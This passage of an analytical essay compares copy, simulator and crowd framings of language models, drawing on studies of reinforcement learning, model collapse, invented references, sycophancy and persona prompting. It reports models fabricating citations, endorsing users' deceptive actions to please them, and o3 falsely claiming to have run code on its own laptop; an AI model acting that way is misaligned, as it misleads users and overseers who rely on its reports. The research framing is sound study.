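There is a deeper problem with saying that a solution was already "in" the base model. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 gives every text some probability, much as the digits of pi probably contain every text somewhere. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The chance of producing the whole solution is about one in 10⁴⁶. Raise the figure for each token to 0.999 and the chance becomes 37%. Whether that counts as a new ability or as better access to an old one is a matter of definition, but nobody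 could have got the solution out of the base model by asking it repeatedly. (A real solution has many acceptable wordings, so the true odds would be better.)

Training couldn't get from one in 10⁴⁶ to 37% directly either, because the model would never succeed. Training needs easier problems that the model sometimes solves. A curriculum supplies these, usually by starting with easier problems and making them harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in direct reply to the 2025 study, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

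Better scores after longer training don't settle whether a model has gained new abilities. Olmo 3's mathematics score kept rising with more reinforcement learning, but that score measures how often single attempts succeed, which both sides expect to rise. The small models that apparently learned hard chess puzzles during fine-tuning are better evidence for new abilities. The 2025 study is probably right about the training it examined, but it doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do, because the outcome of training depends on which problems the model practises on and in what order.

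### Checking new mathematics

Mathematics tests for language models usually use problems whose answers are already known to the people who set them, which makes marking possible. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can solve such problems, not that it can discover something nobody knew.

OpenAI's mathematical papers are a more direct test. In October 2026 the company published 722 of them, written by a model it hadn't released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

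A Lean check doesn't require trusting OpenAI or the model, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement matches the paper's claim and whether the result is new. The papers without Lean proofs have less support, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors.

### The argument that self-training must fail

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that a model can't improve by learning from its own output. Suppose each new model trains on a mixture of human text and text from the previous model:

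training text = α × human text + (1 − α) × model text.

Zenil argues that if α falls towards zero, rare material disappears, because any finite sample misses some of it. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from 37% of samples of a thousand phrases, and a model that copies such a sample exactly will never produce the phrase again. Zenil argues that small errors would also accumulate, because there would be no human text to correct them.

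If the model can fit any mixture perfectly, even a modest share of human text changes this. With α fixed at 0.1, the first model's errors shrink by a tenth in each round, to about 12% of their original size after 20 rounds.

Zenil supports the argument with a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It implies that a model holds at most the information about the world that its training data contained, and that processing its own output can't restore what it lost. The January version of the paper concludes that current models can recombine what people have written but can't produce new knowledge. It recommends adding methods to search for short programs that could have generated the data.

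The theorem is sound, but it doesn't rule out new mathematics. A proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already have, so in this sense it contains no new information, but it can remain unknown until someone works it out. A longer, later version of the paper includes much of this argument. It states that more computing can make explanations accessible without creating information, and it no longer claims that a neural network can't generate a novel proposition.

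Even the January version exempts cases where a formal, executable system defines the right answer. Proof checkers and program tests are such systems, so the argument doesn't apply to the training that matters most for mathematics and code. It is stronger for open-ended chat, where the judge is often another language model with its own faults.

The later version includes an experiment that supports this division. A program had to identify which of many simple rules had generated a string of binary digits, given only the first eight. When it added its own predictions to the evidence for 14 rounds, it predicted further digits with 54% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. When each round instead revealed one true digit at random, accuracy reached 99%. In both cases the program's conclusions agreed perfectly with its accumulated evidence, so that agreement did not indicate progress.

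Zenil also reports that, given 16 digits, a standard statistical compressor predicted the next digit with a far lower loss than a small neural network did. But the compressor was no better at continuing the sequence (both were right about 54% of the time), and it almost never found the rule. Better compression therefore doesn't always come from having found the rule, though a test with so little data isn't direct evidence about large language models.

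### What each framing has to give up

The copy framing is wrong if it means that every answer is a stored passage or a blurred version of one. No stored table explains five-digit addition, and the answers to the slope questions depended on documents that taught a method. The weaker claim that a model stores some books nearly whole, along with many individual facts, still holds. The factual questions in Ruis's study support it, since their answers often appeared in the documents that most influenced the model.

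Answers that no writer had written contradict the crowd framing's idea that a model chooses among answers people have given. Pooling weak chess players can produce a stronger one, but only by picking moves that such players make. An answer nobody has written has no share of the mixture and can't win a vote. The framing can still hold for methods. The smaller Command R model drew on 18 documents that explained how to calculate a slope, so the people who wrote them contributed to answers they never gave.

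Reinforcement learning deliberately trains a model to go beyond what any writer of its training text would have done, so the simulator framing can no longer treat those writers as a limit on what the model can do. The framing still explains why a reasoning model decodes a likely sentence more accurately than an unlikely one, because the model began as a predictor of text and still behaves like one in some ways. The framing is also compatible with an Assistant that has skills no character in the training text had, but a reader can no longer work out what that Assistant can do by asking who might have written its answers.

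## The same behaviour under three descriptions

The copy, simulator and crowd framings differ on what the hidden source of a text is. It is a particular document in the copy framing, a writer with a purpose and a manner in the simulator framing, and a population of writers in the crowd framing. The hidden-source formula allows for all three, because a prompt can narrow the possible sources a lot or a little. The opening of *1984* narrows them to one document. A request for a furious hotel review leaves many possible documents but only one kind of writer, and "Name a colour" rules out almost no writers.

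Each framing therefore suggests its own experiment. To test the copy framing, researchers can vary how often a document occurs in the training text. For the simulator framing they can vary the speaker in the prompt, and for the crowd framing the proportions of views among the writers. (The copy and crowd experiments overlap, because adding copies of a document also changes the proportions.)

### Invented references

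Chatbots often cite papers that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four collections of research papers against bibliographic databases. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, mainly because of formatting problems or unusual sources, so the team counted only the increase since then. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references.

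In the copy framing, an invented reference is a blurred record. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for papers about a method of ranking customers by their purchases, cited a nonexistent 2010 article by four authors. Two of the surnames, the start of the title and the journal name come from different real publications. The result looks like a collage, though GenLaw warns against taking that comparison literally, since a model doesn't fetch several works and splice them together.

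Niimi then had GPT-4.1 suggest 100 papers on twenty topics in computer science. Fifteen references were correct, 68 were for real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were for papers that don't exist. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with citation count (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale). Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the record almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers. The copy framing predicts this pattern, although citation counts are only a stand-in for how often a record occurs in the training text.

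The crowd framing predicts that models will name famous scholars too often, because so many people cite them. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model credited an invented title to a real author, that author had on average 68.8% more publications than people who wrote comparable real references. The real papers that models suggest are also famous. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which about 90% of the real references from GPT-4o were among the top 10% most cited in their field. But the copy framing predicts this too, since the records of the most cited scholars and papers are also the most repeated.

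In the simulator framing, the model is portraying a scholar who has references to give. In many fields the last author of a paper is usually more senior than the first, but Zhao and colleagues found this pattern 12 percentage points weaker in invented references. This counts against the idea that the model is portraying a very competent scholar.

The essay *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* raises a broader objection to describing the model as a simulator. ChatGPT will review a film that doesn't exist in the voice of a truthful character such as Spock, who ought to say that he hasn't seen it. According to the essay, this happens because people who haven't seen a film rarely post online to say so, which leaves a crowd of people with opinions. Readers replied that the model might be simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. That is possible, but it defends the simulator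 description by choosing the character after seeing the answer. A fairer test would state in the prompt that the film might not exist and that the reviewer always checks.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), explains why a model would guess at all. Their argument about base models concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, they expect a base model to give wrong answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. The number of facts that occur once indicates how many more never occur, and a model whose probabilities match its training text will produce plausible dates for those too. Unlike Guo and Li's proof, which relied on limited memory, this argument relies on the training text providing too little evidence.

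Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer. On those benchmarks, a model that is 30% sure of an answer would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer would lose one point, so the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, which is worse than the zero for abstaining.

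Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references were invented. Every model invented a larger share when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for foundational work, which fits the copy framing because recent papers have had less time to be mentioned. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the models gave any. This fits the simulator framing, in which a request for references leads the model to simulate a writer who has a bibliography.

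Naser also found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Invented titles tend to differ from model to model. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. A vote among models therefore works well here, though it will also favour famous papers.

None of the framings predicts the internal signals identified in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). These signals indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Changing them could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

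Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment before a model starts its reply. They compared its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance. Across ten small models, the difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network in earlier layers favoured answering, and later parts did not counter this enough. A small classifier that used the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

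These questions covered general knowledge and reading comprehension and didn't ask for references. Still, the results suggest that models invent some answers because they fail to act on a sign that they don't know, and a blurred archive wouldn't contain such a sign. The copy framing best predicts which references will be wrong, but what the training text and the tests reward is more useful for understanding why the model gives a reference anyway.

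### Flattery

An assistant flatters a user when it agrees with an opinion or approves of an action because the user seems to want it to. The copy framing doesn't easily explain this, because a stored answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. In the simulator framing, the user's message is evidence about the conversation, and the Assistant may be a character who likes to please. A simple crowd would agree with users about as often as people agree with one another.

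*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. This rules out a crowd that simply reflects how people respond to each other, but a smaller crowd, the people who rate a model's answers, might still explain the result. If these raters prefer answers that agree with them, preference training will make agreement more common than it was in the web text.

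There is also some evidence that the network represents the Assistant's flattery and human flattery in similar ways. Marks and colleagues describe a feature that is strongly active on text in which people flatter each other. When researchers artificially strengthened it, the Assistant began to flatter too. This supports the simulator framing's account of how a model flatters, but it doesn't explain why models flatter so much more than people do.

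A better experiment would show the same opinion to a base model and the assistant built from it, once as the user's and once as a stranger's. A copy should respond the same way to both versions. If only the assistant treated them differently, post-training would be the likely cause. Cheng's comparison is between finished assistants and people, so it can't show whether post-training is responsible.

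### "Our ancestors"

Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". It may have used a stock phrase that is common in articles about diet and evolution, so the copy framing can explain the wording without assuming that the model was playing a character. The crowd framing explains it just as easily, since nearly everyone who has written about human ancestors was human. In the simulator framing, the model was portraying the Assistant as somebody with human ancestors.

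Other examples are harder to attribute to a stock phrase. Marks and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also said it had miscopied a number by hand because the number had wrapped onto a new line on the screen. Programmers do say such things, but o3 was explaining a mistake in the current conversation with a story about a particular speaker who has a laptop and eyes.

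Marks and colleagues also mention that features for chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, are commonly active while a model writes as the Assistant. The network therefore seems to represent the Assistant as a mixture of human and machine.

To test these explanations, a researcher could ask the Assistant, a human doctor and a robot in a novel the same question about sugar, and count how often each one wrote "our ancestors". If the robot used the phrase as often as the doctor, the phrase would probably be a habit of wording. If the robot switched to "human ancestors" and the Assistant didn't, that would be evidence that the model portrays the Assistant as partly human. Marks and colleagues give individual examples rather than rates, so their evidence isn't yet enough to decide between the two.

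### Training on a model's own text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The models got steadily worse. By the ninth, a passage that had begun with church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

When each model is trained on its predecessor's output, the copy framing predicts that every detail will fade, as in a photocopy of a photocopy. The crowd framing predicts that unusual views will disappear while common ones stay unchanged. The simulator framing predicts that oddities will spread, because each model learns to continue its predecessor's odd passages as if a writer had meant them.

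The ten writers who disagreed about boiling an egg show how a crowd can lose variety without its answers becoming blurred. Six say 6 minutes and four say 11, so two answers drawn at random have a 48% chance of differing. Suppose each new model trains on ten answers from the previous one and reproduces their proportions exactly. Chance makes one answer slightly more common in each round, and the change carries over to the next model. The chance that two answers differ falls by a tenth per round on average, to about 6% after twenty rounds. Eventually all the answers are the same and as precise as ever, but in 40% of such experiments they will be the minority's 11 minutes.

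The outcome changes if each model trains on all the answers so far, including the first ten. Each new batch is then a smaller part of the total and can shift the proportions less, so the chance that two answers differ levels off at about 45% on average.

Experiments support this. In Shumailov's study, there was only a small decline when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each model's text to the original data instead of replacing it, and the collapse didn't occur. Their setup is more realistic, because old web pages don't disappear when new ones appear, although the share of human writing in new crawls is falling.

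All three framings predict that keeping the original text will help, so these results aren't evidence for one over the others. The warning about collapse applies to unselected text that replaces its source, so it doesn't count against the deliberate use of model-written text in training Olmo 3.

### Asking a group instead of "you"

The framing can also affect how people use a chatbot. In *Don't think of LLMs as entities but as simulators*, a post that Blockchain News dates to 7 December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy advises people to ask a model who would be a good group to explore a topic and what those people would say, instead of asking what the model thinks.

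Karpathy argues that there is no "you" that has considered the topic over time and come to a view. A model can simulate many perspectives, and a question addressed to "you" makes it answer as a personality implied by its fine-tuning data. This is close to the persona selection model, though "there is no you" is a bit strong for an assistant whose preferences show up even in simulated coin tosses. A safer claim is that the question gets the opinion of one character, which the developer's training did much to shape.

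Tests of a related trick are discouraging. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) told six models to answer as experts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a brief one and 66.3% with a long one. One model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to answer as a mathematician. Personas did improve writing and some other tasks. On one safety test, telling models to act as a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests they refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

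In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) likewise found that expert personas didn't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while layperson and toddler personas often reduced it. So describing the speaker can lower a model's accuracy more easily than raise it.

Both studies assigned the model the role of a single expert, whereas Karpathy recommends simulating a group to get a range of views. His advice may well produce more arguments to consider, but these tests give no reason to expect more accurate ones. Agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right, as is agreement among repeated answers from one model.

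### The mistakes each framing encourages

Expectations based on something true about a technology can still mislead people. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* describes how early users of ChatGPT gave it hard sums because it was a computer, and assumed its wrong answers were a glitch. Describing a language model as a copy, a simulator or a crowd can mislead people in similar ways.

| Framing | What it brings out | What it hides | Mistake if used alone |
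|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Recited passages, and errors about rarely mentioned facts | Methods that work on new problems, and the effect of the speaker | Treating every answer as a quotation or a garbled one |
| Simulator | Changes of voice, and traits that carry over between tasks | Limits of memory, and habits that persist across characters | Inventing a character to explain any answer after the fact |
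| Crowd | Common opinions, shared errors and missing minorities | The consistency of one speaker, and changes made by post-training | Taking an assistant's answer for what most people think |
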